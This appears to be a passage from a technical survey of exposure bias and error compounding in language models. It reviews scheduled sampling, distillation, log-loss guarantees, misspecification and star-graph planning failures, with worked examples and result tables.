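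The evidence that k, the number of key tokens, grows slowly with text length is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, a 10,000-token text has 900 key tokens and is correct 0.01 per cent of the time. The decline is still exponential, but eleven times slower. The argument also requires the error rates of ordinary tokens to fall fast enough that their sum stays bounded however long the text gets. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

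They also cite majority voting, which means sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer. It raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, which they consider incompatible with uniform compounding. That conclusion seems too strong, because voting can help even when most chains fail. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can still be the most common.

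LeCun's formula and the key-token reply are both about correctness, and neither measures how far samples are from the distribution of human text. People make mistakes too, so even a perfect sampler of human text would almost never write a flawless book. Greedy decoding can also get stuck repeating a true sentence a hundred times, which is unlike human text but contains no factual error.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an exponential decline from more general assumptions. An output counts as acceptable if it lies within some tolerance of a reference answer. Suppose that at every step, as long as the text is still acceptable, there is a probability of at least e that the next token alone would exceed the tolerance. The chance of an acceptable output of L tokens is then at most

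$$\gamma(L)\,e^{-eL}$$

where the factor γ(L), which is never above 1, accounts for drift from earlier errors. (The e that carries the exponent is the base of natural logarithms.) No independence is necessary, but Majumdar assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, which excludes recovery from the start.

The theorem also applies to models with no exposure bias. The reference is one sample from the possible answers, and a second person's answer to an open-ended prompt would usually differ from it. If two writers choose the same next word half the time, they agree on all of the next 20 words about once in a million attempts. A perfect predictor's rate of exact matches would fall just as fast. An exponential fall in agreement with a reference is therefore weak evidence that training on human prefixes did any harm.

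Majumdar also argues that errors do more damage in poetry than in code, because tokens in a poem depend on one another over long distances, while tokens in code depend mostly on nearby ones. This is plausible, but the bounds as stated do not establish it. For code, γ(L) is at least exp(−cL) for some unspecified constant c. But by definition γ(L) is at least exp(−L/2) for any kind of text, so poetry satisfies the same bound with c = 1/2. A companion result, more useful in practice, shows that a checker reduces the drift if it inspects the text as it grows and repairs faults that the model does not recover from by itself. Such checkers are much easier to build for code, where syntax and types can be tested locally.

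### Training on the model's own prefixes

If unfamiliar prefixes cause the drift, the natural fix is to include the model's own output in training, as Bengio and colleagues did with scheduled sampling. At each position in a training text, the method randomly adds either the human token or one the model has just produced to the prefix. The model is always trained to predict the human token. The share of human tokens in the prefix starts at 100 per cent, because an untrained model would fill it with noise, and falls as training goes on.

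The method improved image captions, raising their BLEU-4 score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Bengio and colleagues won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning contest with it. Training only on the model's own tokens lowered the score to 11.2. In one control, inserting words picked uniformly at random still raised the score to 29.2, which complicates the explanation because those words bear no relation to the mistakes the model makes. In a second experiment, on sentence parsing, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from closing the gap between training and use or from less overfitting.

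Scheduled sampling can give the model the wrong token to predict. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a training sentence "I took a long walk" for which the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so scheduled sampling trains the model to write "walk" again.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this defect does not go away with more data. For texts of two tokens, let a be the share of human tokens in the prefix. If the model predicts the first token correctly, the prediction of the second that minimises the scheduled-sampling loss is

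$$q(x_2\mid x_1)=a\,p(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-a)\,p(x_2)$$

When the model's own token replaces the human one, the target still comes from the human text, whose first token the model never saw. The model's best prediction is then how common each second token is overall. Suppose that half of all texts read "hot tea" and half read "iced coffee". If the human token is kept with probability a = 0.5, the ideal model gives "tea" a probability of 0.75 after "hot", and a quarter of its samples read "hot coffee" or "iced tea", which appear in none of the texts. As a approaches zero, that proportion rises to a half, because the model learns to ignore the tokens it wrote, which also keeps its mistakes from affecting later predictions.

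Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling won the contest because its users stopped training long before it reached this optimum. He also doubted that training only on human-written prefixes causes the drift. He thought the problem was log loss itself, which only lightly penalizes a model for giving probability to text that people never write. A model too simple to match the text distribution will then spread its probability too widely, whatever prefixes it trains on.

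Ranzato and colleagues gradually replaced word-by-word targets with a score for the whole text. Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary training and then lets the model write the last two or three words of each text. A score such as BLEU compares the finished text with a human reference, and training reinforces texts that score higher than expected. The model writes more of each text as training continues, until it writes the whole text. On German-to-English translation, the BLEU score under greedy decoding rose from 17.74 to 20.73.

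MIXER changes both the prefixes and the objective, so the gain can't be credited to the prefixes alone. Ranzato and colleagues also tried feeding the model a blend of its own top predictions while keeping the usual word-by-word loss, and that scored 17.77 on translation, about the same as ordinary training. MIXER also doesn't train the model to match the text distribution, because its objective most rewards producing whichever text scores best. In their summarization experiment, a model trained on ROUGE, a different overlap score from BLEU, got 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for ordinary training.

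On-policy distillation comes closest to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, so the target always fits the student's own text. Dhakal and colleagues compared such methods using a 120-million-parameter student and a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 teacher. They used plain sampling and scored the outputs by their overlap with reference answers on five sets of instructions.

| Method | Texts used in training | Average ROUGE-L score |
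|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | Fixed | 17.20 |
| GKD | Student's own | 17.51 |
| DistiLLM | Student's own | 17.88 |
| MiniLLM | Student's own | 21.32 |
| DistillLens | Fixed | 21.12 |
| DistillLens with MiniLLM | Both | 21.86 |

Two of the on-policy methods barely improved on standard distillation. DistillLens, which trains the student's intermediate layers to resemble the teacher's, nearly matched the best on-policy method without using any student-generated text for training. Dhakal and colleagues report that it also lowered the excess error. This fits the idea that exposure bias amplifies errors of fit, because removing more of those errors leaves less to amplify. On-policy training is also slower, since the student has to generate text throughout.

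A student model can learn from its teacher only how the teacher continues a faulty text. Where the teacher drifts from human writing, the student learns to drift too, and the strongest available model has no better model to learn from. Human continuations could in principle replace the teacher's, but no corpus contains them, because almost any passage of a few dozen words that a model samples is new. Developers could pay people to write some, but would first have to tell them whether to repair a nonsensical sentence, such as one about a lifeboat's widow, or carry on as if it made sense. The text distribution doesn't determine which instruction is right.

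## The view that log loss and self-recovery keep the drift small

Critics of the exposure bias explanation accept that a model trains on human prefixes and generates from its own, but they doubt that this difference does much harm. In the two-state chain above, samples stay close to human text if few texts derail or if derailed texts soon recover. A theorem about log loss suggests that derailments can be rare even in long texts, and experiments on generated text suggest that recovery is quick.

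### Teacher forcing as a consequence of maximum likelihood

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that training on human prefixes follows from maximizing the probability of human texts, because the chain rule splits the log probability of a text into a sum of the log probabilities of each token given the tokens before it in that text. If the prefixes contained the model's own tokens instead, the sum would no longer be the log probability of the text.

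A model trained with the method can still fit the training texts perfectly, so the remaining difficulty is generalising to new ones. Schmidt proposes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise under some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated one. A reader who finds a sample incoherent is applying such a measure.

Log loss on test texts can miss errors that a reader would notice. Schmidt imagines a model that gives equal probability to several new texts outside the test set, some plausible and one malformed. The probability given to each text raises the test loss by the same amount, so the loss cannot distinguish the malformed text from the plausible ones.

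On this view, remedies such as scheduled sampling work as regularisation, a change to training that discourages memorising. Schmidt notes that these methods also improve log loss on test texts, which regularisation could do whether or not exposure bias was a problem. Regularisation would also explain why Bengio and colleagues got better image captions even when they put random words in the prefix.

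The argument shows that teacher forcing has the right training objective, but not how close a model trained on finite data comes to meeting it. It is compatible with the opposing view, because poor predictions after model-written prefixes would also be a failure to generalise.

### Replacing the model's prefix with a human one

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) directly tested whether model-written prefixes cause the drift. If they do, a human prefix should clearly improve what the model writes next, and the improvement should grow with the length of the prefix. The main model was a 16-layer Transformer-XL trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia, half of WikiText-103, with a test perplexity of 27.81. A three-layer recurrent network gave similar results.

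The procedure was as follows.

1. Take 20 tokens of human text as a prompt.
2. Extend it by 20 to 100 tokens, using either the human continuation or a plain sample from the model.
3. Let the model write the next 20 tokens.
4. Score 10,000 such continuations against 10,000 human passages, and divide the score after human prefixes by the score after model prefixes.

A ratio of 1 means that the model's own prefixes did no harm. The scores included BLEU for quality and backward BLEU for diversity, which measures how much of the phrasing in human text appears in the samples.

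These scores ignore whether a continuation fits its prefix, so He and colleagues also compared next-token probabilities. Because that requires a known text distribution, they used a 16-layer model as the source of all "human" text and trained a four-layer student on samples from it. They then divided the student's average distance from the source on student-written prefixes by its average distance on source-written ones. They measured distance with total variation and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but has an upper limit.

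| Ratio | 20-token prefix | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (BLEU) | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Diversity (backward BLEU) | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| Next token, total variation | 1.005 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Next token, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Quality, shuffled human prefix | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Next token, Jensen–Shannon, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

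Using the model's own prefixes lowered the scores by 1 or 2 per cent, and the loss hardly grew with length. Diversity may be an exception, because its ratio rises by more than the error bars of 0.002 to 0.004, though the effect is tiny. Top-k sampling with k = 40 gave similar results. The last two rows compare intact human prefixes with the same prefixes in scrambled word order, and confirm that the measures can detect damage.

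Each continuation was then rated from 0 to 5 by five crowd workers, with 250 continuations per condition. The workers judged its quality before seeing the context, and then judged how well it fit the context.

| Prefix length | Quality after human / model prefix | Consistency after human / model prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 / 3.72 | 3.43 / 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 / 3.33 | 3.75 / 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 / 3.59 | 3.93 / 3.80 |

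Neither gap widens clearly with length. The quality gap varied by about 0.08 points between runs, which is more than the gap itself, so the ratings rule out a large loss but not a small one. He et al. expected the consistency gap to be larger than the quality gap, because a worse prefix is harder to continue consistently.

A model can have a ratio near 1 and still write bad text. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the prefix and picks words by their overall frequency would pass the test but write gibberish. In an earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), they also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing. Most of its ratios were below 1, so it did better from its own prefixes than from human ones, but its creators acknowledge that it performs worse than models trained the ordinary way.

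In the earlier version, He and colleagues also argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a large ratio. Suppose half of all texts begin with A and half with B, but the model writes A 90 per cent of the time. Its next prediction is off by 0.4 in total variation after A and exact after B. The average error is 0.2 on human prefixes and 0.36 on the model's, a ratio of 1.8. He and colleagues consider such a model implausible because better predictions after B suggest that B was more common in the training texts, in which case the model should also write B more often.

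This reasoning works for common prefixes. It is weaker for stray tokens, because training provides no direct evidence about what should follow them.

*Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) reports the opposite result. The model's continuations were worse after prefixes from unseen texts than after prefixes from the training data, and longer prefixes made them worse. He and colleagues object that the experiment mostly measures the gap between training and test performance, because both kinds of prefix came from the data rather than the model.

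### Recovery from damaged prefixes

To test whether damage to a prefix grows or fades, He and colleagues shuffled a human prefix, or replaced 30 per cent of its tokens with random ones, and let the model continue before they scored its text. The longer the model had been writing, the less the damaged prefix harmed its text. They call this self-recovery, and suggest that it offsets the distortion from the model's own prefixes before it can build up.

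The paper's examples show that the model can recover grammar without recovering sense. One prompt introduced Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. After 120 shuffled tokens, the model wrote a sensible sentence about the man who replaced Headlam in October 1942. After 120 random tokens, it wrote about a politician who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". BLEU, which counts short overlaps, barely reflects the difference between grammatical text and sensible text.

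Scrambled words also differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, which can be grammatical but senseless, like "the lifeboat's widow".

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the prompt and prefix together never exceeded 120 tokens, while reasoning models write thousands. The closest later studies use questions with a correct answer, so they test whether a model returns to that answer rather than to human-like prose.

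In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of the input to small transformers and to five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The small transformers could compensate for the damage even though they had trained only on clean sequences. A model can therefore learn to recover without seeing faulty prefixes in training, contrary to the strongest form of the exposure bias argument. But recovery was not reliable, and a simple classifier could partly predict failures from the activity of the model's first layer.

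*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tests recovery in a setting closer to generation. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model then inserted an error, such as "15" for "1.5", and the first model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. According to the paper, models can correct such errors within the same answer.

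A model's own errors can be harder to recover from. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, to problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The researchers cut each solution at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 new continuations from each cut. In the examples shown, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how common such drops are. It does show that the recovery rate can fall sharply partway through a text, whereas the two-state chain assumes a constant r.

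### A bound with no term for length

If mistakes are rare enough, recovery hardly matters. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that training with log loss can bring the model's distribution over whole texts close to the true one, with a guarantee that does not weaken as texts get longer. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

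Here x ranges over whole texts. The value is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no text in common. The total variation distance is at most the square root of this value.

Let Π (a capital pi) be the set of models that training can choose from, called the model class, and let |Π| be the number of models in it. Let n be the number of independent training texts, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky training set. Suppose that the class contains the text distribution p, and that training selects the model q̂ with the lowest log loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

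$$D_H^2(p,\hat q)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate models, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0037. The total variation distance is then at most 0.061, regardless of the texts' length.

This bound has a short proof. Take a wrong candidate q at squared distance D² from p. Averaged over texts drawn from p, the square root of q(x)/p(x) is 1 − D²/2. The training texts are independent, so the product of these square roots over n texts averages (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The candidate q has a log loss as low as p's on the training texts only if the product is at least 1, and the chance of that is no larger than the product's average. Summing over all candidates, the chance that any model at least this far from p has a log loss as low as p's is at most |Π|e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the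 length of the texts, because each text counts as one observation.

This does not contradict the sum over tokens, which grows with length when the error per token is fixed. The theorem instead fixes the number of training texts, so longer texts supply more tokens to learn from.

Suppose the texts are sequences of T coin tosses and the model has to learn the probability of heads. The n training texts contain nT tosses, so the model's expected excess loss is about 1/(2nT) nats per toss. Over a text of T tosses this adds up to about 1/(2n), which does not depend on the length of the text. With 100 training texts, the total is about 0.005 nats whether each text has 100 tosses or 10,000.

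More tokens do not always provide more information, because the tokens in a text depend on one another. Foster and colleagues note that for several standard losses, this dependence keeps the average error per step from shrinking as texts get longer. If one text in n is in a language the training set happens to lack, the model may mispredict every token in it, so the KL divergence grows with the length of the text. But such texts can add no more than their total probability to the Hellinger distance, however many of their tokens the model gets wrong.

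The bound also explains how log loss can avoid the quadratic growth in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, where the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task rises with T. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of disagreeing with the expert anywhere in the sequence is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. If that distance doesn't grow with length, mistakes do limited damage even when the model never recovers from them.

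Human writers vary, so a weaker guarantee applies to text. If the total score of a text lies between 0 and R, the model's expected shortfall is roughly R√(log|Π|/n). When the score is a single grade between 0 and 1, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the text's length. When the score counts faulty tokens, R equals the length T, so the number of faults may grow in proportion to length, but the fraction of tokens that are faulty does not grow with it.

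Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates for every model class, even if it queries the expert as DAgger does. They still expect such queries to help in some cases, such as when the expert's behaviour is hard to learn but its way of correcting mistakes is easy.

### The assumption behind the bound

The theoretical case assumes realisability, meaning that some model in the class equals the text distribution p exactly. The proof relies on this because the selected model can have a lower log loss than p only if it is close to p. There is no reason to think that any network reproduces human writing exactly, and without realisability the errors can depend on length again.

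The model class Π must also not grow with the text length T. Transformers help by using the same parameters at every position, since separate parameters for each position would make log|Π| proportional to T. Training must also come close to the lowest possible loss over whole texts, because a fixed excess loss per token adds up to a total that grows with T.

The bound is also unhelpful for large networks. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, log|Π| is about 11 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than 11 billion training texts. The theorem does not explain why networks generalise much better than this suggests.

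Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, which makes the assumption true by design. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and Beamrider, an Atari game. As the horizon grew, the imitator's score trailed the original network's by about the same amount in Walker2d and by slightly less in Beamrider. In a simple driving task, the gap grew slightly.

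The language task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The expert and the imitator were both six-layer versions of GPT-2. With the number of training sequences fixed, the imitator's shortfall grew with length, although the paper's introduction describes performance as largely independent of length.

Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings require a more complex expert, and therefore a larger model class. As evidence, they show that the expert's weights grew with string length, much more than in the driving task. This explanation is plausible, but weight size measures complexity only indirectly and does not rule out compounding errors. The scoring also gives no partial credit, since a string gets 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. Ordinary prose has no such test, so the result is weak evidence of how readable a long sample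 would be.

### Reconciling the small and large estimates

The excess error of 39 per cent that Arora and colleagues found in GPT-2 under plain sampling does not necessarily contradict the effect of 1 or 2 per cent that He and colleagues found, because the studies measured different quantities. Arora and colleagues added up the KL divergence over texts of up to 512 tokens, while He and colleagues compared bounded distances at a single position, at most 100 tokens after the prompt.

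Length can explain part of the gap. If the excess error in GPT-2 grew in proportion to length, the error at the hundredth token would be about 15 per cent above its level on human prefixes, which is still far more than 2 per cent.

The choice of distance could explain much of the rest. Suppose that 98 per cent of the model's prefixes are as easy to continue as human ones, with an average KL divergence of 0.5 nats and a total variation distance of 0.4. On the other 2 per cent the model is badly wrong, with a divergence of 10 nats and a distance of 1. These prefixes raise the average divergence from 0.5 to 0.69, or 38 per cent, but raise the average distance only from 0.4 to 0.412, or 3 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with both findings, that most prefixes do no harm and that a few do a lot.

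A test to tell the views apart would need a known source of text, much longer samples and a student model that can represent the source. Researchers could use one model as the source, sample training sets from it and train two students, one with the same architecture and one much smaller. They would vary the number and length of the training texts separately, have both students generate thousands of tokens, and compare each student with the source at every position. The four-layer student of He and colleagues was smaller than its source and generated short texts, and the same-architecture students of Foster and colleagues generated only brackets.

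If log loss is enough to keep the drift small, the distance between the same-architecture student's distribution over whole texts and the source's should stay flat as texts get longer. If training on the source's prefixes causes the drift, that student should drift too, and further training on its own prefixes, with the source supplying the correct probabilities, should reduce the drift more than the same amount of further ordinary training. If only the smaller student drifts, that would suggest poor fit.

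*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) bounds a student model's exposure bias using only the student's errors on the teacher's prefixes. The proof assumes that no prefix is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the student as under the teacher. A prefix containing a stray token breaks this assumption if the teacher almost never writes that token, so a test that averages over typical prefixes without looking closely at rare ones could miss the cases where the two views disagree most.

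## The view that the model cannot fit the text it is trained on

The length-independent guarantee for log loss requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduce the text distribution exactly. When no setting does, statisticians call the model misspecified. Rohatgi and colleagues report that in a growing body of empirical work, much of it on imitation learning, researchers suspect that misspecification is the root cause of errors that build up over a task. For language, this would mean that the model already mispredicts after human prefixes, so its samples would drift even if its mistakes never led to further ones.

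Suppose that half the stories in the training data are about a cat and half about a dog, and that each story mentions its animal ten times, 200 tokens apart. A model that can read only the last 100 tokens cannot see the previous mention, so it gives "cat" and "dog" equal probability each time. Its log loss on human stories is only about 0.003 nats per token above the minimum, but just one in 512 of its samples keeps the same animal throughout. Training the model on its own prefixes would not help, because the previous mention would still be outside the 100 tokens it can read.

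This view fits two earlier findings. In experiments by He and colleagues, giving the model a human prefix hardly improved what it wrote next. Arora and colleagues measured GPT-2's error under plain sampling, and most of that error also occurs on human prefixes. Neither finding explains why the model mispredicts on human prefixes.

*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) separates two causes. Let Π again be the model class, and suppose that training ends with an expected log loss per text at most η above the lowest that any model in Π can reach. Then the trained model q̂ satisfies

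$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat q)\le\min_{q\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\eta$$

The minimum on the right is the misspecification gap, which depends on what the architecture can express. The paper attributes η to imperfect optimisation, though in practice η also includes error from training on finite data. The paper argues that a sufficiently expressive transformer can make the gap as small as desired, but this does not establish how large the gap is for any actual network.

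### How log loss can select the worse generator

If no model in the class is perfect, training has to choose among imperfect ones. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the quality of that choice by an approximation factor C, defined by

$$D_H^2(p,\hat q)\le C\cdot\min_{q\in\Pi}D_H^2(p,q)+\text{(a term that vanishes with more data)}$$

If C were 1, training on enough data would find the best generator in the class by Hellinger distance. For log loss, C can grow in proportion to the length T, so when the best model is at a squared distance of ε², training can select one at a squared distance of order ε²T, up to the maximum possible distance.

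Their example uses only two models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every text is a prompt followed by 100 letters. Of the prompts, 0.1 per cent are red, 46 per cent are blue and the rest are white. People always write 100 b's after a red prompt and 100 a's after any other.

Model A is perfect after blue and white prompts, but after a red prompt it gives each b a probability of only 0.01. Model B is perfect after red and white prompts, but after a blue prompt it starts with a b one time in five, then correctly continues with a's.

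| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that cause trouble | 0.1% | 46% |
| Log loss per text (nats) | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.097 |
| Samples with a fault | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Minimising log loss selects Model B, which produces about ninety times as many faulty samples as Model A. A red text adds 4.6 nats to Model A's log loss at each of its 100 letters, or 460 nats in all. Although only one text in 1,000 is red, that still averages 0.46 nats per text. A blue text adds 0.22 nats to Model B's log loss, and does so only once. The Hellinger distance is capped for each prompt, so the length of Model A's failure hardly affects it.

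Longer texts widen the gap. With 200 letters, Model A's log loss doubles to 0.92 nats, although it still fails on only 0.1 per cent of prompts. Training would select Model B even if 92 per cent of prompts were blue, and 18 per cent of Model B's samples would then contain a fault. More data would not change the choice, because it would only make the estimates of the two losses more accurate.

If Model A gave b's a probability of zero, a single red text in the training data would make its log loss infinite, and training would select Model B no matter how rare red prompts were. Rohatgi and colleagues show that tiny but nonzero probabilities have the same effect, so C has no upper limit in general. If no token is ever more than W times as likely under the text distribution as under any model in the class, then C is at most of order T log W for a fixed risk of an unlucky training set.

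Rohatgi and colleagues call this growth "error amplification", but in the example no mistake leads to another. Model B's error on the first letter does not affect the other 99. The dependence on length comes entirely from the choice between the models, so the mechanism differs from compounding error.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that the effect of length depends on the measure of distance. Model B is better by forward KL divergence, which training minimises, at 0.10 nats compared with 0.46 for the other model. But the share of faulty samples matters more to someone reading them, and by that measure Model B is worse.

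### Whether another training method could choose better

The training data contain enough information to make a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator (rho-estimator), which compares each model with every rival on whole texts. If r is the model's probability for a text divided by the rival's, the text counts against the model by

$$\tau(r)=\frac{\sqrt{1/r}-1}{\sqrt{1/r}+1}$$

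This number always lies between −1 and 1. The method selects the model whose worst result against any other model is best. In the example, a red text now counts almost 1 against Model A, instead of 460 nats. Averaged over all prompts, red texts count 0.001 against Model A and blue texts count 0.026 against Model B, so the method selects Model A. The method's approximation factor is constant regardless of length.

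The ρ-estimator is impractical for training a network because it requires searching over pairs of models and its score does not split into one term per token. Developers can still use it to choose among a handful of models they have already trained.

Methods that add up a separate loss for each token cannot, in general, get as close to the text distribution as the best model in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any procedure that settles the predictor for the first position, then the second, and so on, without looking at later positions. For some model class and some text distribution, the resulting model's squared distance from the text distribution is of order T times the smallest available in the class, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence, even with unlimited data. The theorem also covers some methods that query an expert, so correcting the model on its own prefixes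 does not always solve the problem.

This barrier may have little practical effect. It applies most naturally to models with separate parameters for every position, whereas a transformer shares parameters across positions. In the construction behind the proof, the best model's squared distance is 2^(−T). At 100 tokens that is about 10^(−30), and even a hundred times that would be undetectable. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

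Their last main result is about computing time. It uses autoregressive linear models, which compute a fixed list of numerical features for each prefix and candidate token and learn only how to weight them, like a transformer with all but its last layer frozen. Ordinary gradient methods learn the text distribution efficiently if this class of models contains it. Otherwise, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation factor, or even one that grows like log T.

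The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a problem from cryptography, is hard. The task is to find which bits of a string determine whether a hidden sum is odd or even, when some of the answers are randomly wrong. The theorem does not rule out a factor such as √T. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the text in blocks of K tokens and reduces the factor to order T/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K. The hardness result does not apply to distillation, where the learner has access to the source's probabilities.

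### From the worst case to transformers

None of these theorems is a measurement of a language model trained on text. The two-model example also depends on the class being so small. Suppose the class also contained mixtures, which pick Model A or Model B at random before each text and use it for the whole text. The mixture with the lowest log loss would use Model A about 99 per cent of the time, and only 0.2 per cent of its samples would contain a fault. The 1 per cent chance of using Model B reduces the log loss on a red text from 460 nats to about 4.5.

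A large network can represent many such compromises, so training it with log loss may work much better than the worst case suggests, though how much better has to be measured.

The approximation factor may also be uninformative for pre-training. Over thousands of tokens, even the best available network could be almost as far from the text distribution as the Hellinger distance allows, and then a factor of 1 would guarantee almost nothing. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pre-training.

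### A predictor that training does not find

A model can also mispredict human text even when its architecture could represent the right predictor. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a small puzzle on a star graph, in which several arms lead away from a central node. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then gives the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

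Suppose the arms are 3→7→1→8 and 3→5→2→9, and the goal is 9. The answer is 3, 5, 2, 9. Choosing 5 over 7 requires looking ahead, but the path is easy to find by tracing the edges backwards from 9.

Teacher forcing rewards a shortcut instead. When the model has to predict 2, its prefix already contains 3 and 5 from the correct answer, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 5. It can find 9 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

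Once the model has learned the lookup, it needs to work out the whole path only to predict the first node after the centre. That single token gives little guidance, because an error in any step of the calculation makes the answer wrong. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to search, and almost all of them do no better than chance.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 Large, which Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on 200,000 graphs of each shape and tested on new graphs of the same shape.

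| Arms, nodes per path | Guessing an arm | Teacher forcing | Predicting the first node only | Answer hidden from the input | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2, 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5, 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10, 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20, 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Under teacher forcing, the model did no better than guessing an arm at random, and neither did a smaller transformer or Mamba, a recurrent network. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) reproduces the chance-level result.

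The other columns help explain the failure. The first node is just as hard to learn by itself, so the shortcut does harm by using up the guidance that the later nodes could have given. Hiding the answer, by replacing it in the input with dummy tokens, makes the lookup impossible, and the model then solved three of the five shapes. In most cases where this method failed, the model could not even fit the training data. Writing the path backwards worked for every shape, so the network was able to follow the edges.

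### Snowballing errors and missing plans

Bachmann and Nagarajan contrast this failure with snowballing, in which a nearly correct predictor's occasional errors ruin a long answer. A teacher-forced model on a star graph fails at the first node and hardly at all afterwards. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small transformer the correct first node, it followed paths of 40 nodes with almost no loss of accuracy.

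"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" concludes that a program that checks the output and backtracks can correct a model whose errors accumulate, but not one that never learned the plan. This is too strong for star graphs. A model that picks one of five arms at random finds the right one after five attempts on average, and it is easy to check whether a path ends at the goal. Retrying becomes impractical when a text contains many such choices and they can be checked only together, once the text is finished. Ten choices with five options each would take about ten million attempts on average.

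Such failures would barely raise the log loss. Choosing at random among five options adds log 5, or 1.6 nats, to the loss of a text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.0016 nats per token, even though the choice is wrong four times out of five.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects story writing. A writer plans a friend's apparent betrayal around a secret that is revealed later. A teacher-forced model might learn only to explain betrayals already in the prefix, not to set them up, and so produce arbitrary twists with contrived resolutions. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

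The analogy is also imperfect because the star graph's prompt fixes the goal, so only one first node is right, while a story's opening usually allows many endings. By the chain rule, a sampler can match human stories without the ending being fixed in advance. The analogy works better when the prompt specifies the ending, or when the differences between good and poor openings show only much later.

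### Repairs and the dispute over their meaning

Several groups have solved star graphs by changing what the model predicts. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports solving them reliably with an objective that does not depend on left-to-right order. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trains the model to predict two tokens ahead. A simplified transformer learned to reason backwards from the goal on graphs with two arms, and an eight-layer transformer showed the same attention pattern on graphs with five arms.

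Models that don't have to generate text from left to right can still fail. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tests models that start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens in any order. On graphs with five arms, the model learned to work backwards from the goal in some training runs, but in others it guessed from the left as a teacher-forced model does.

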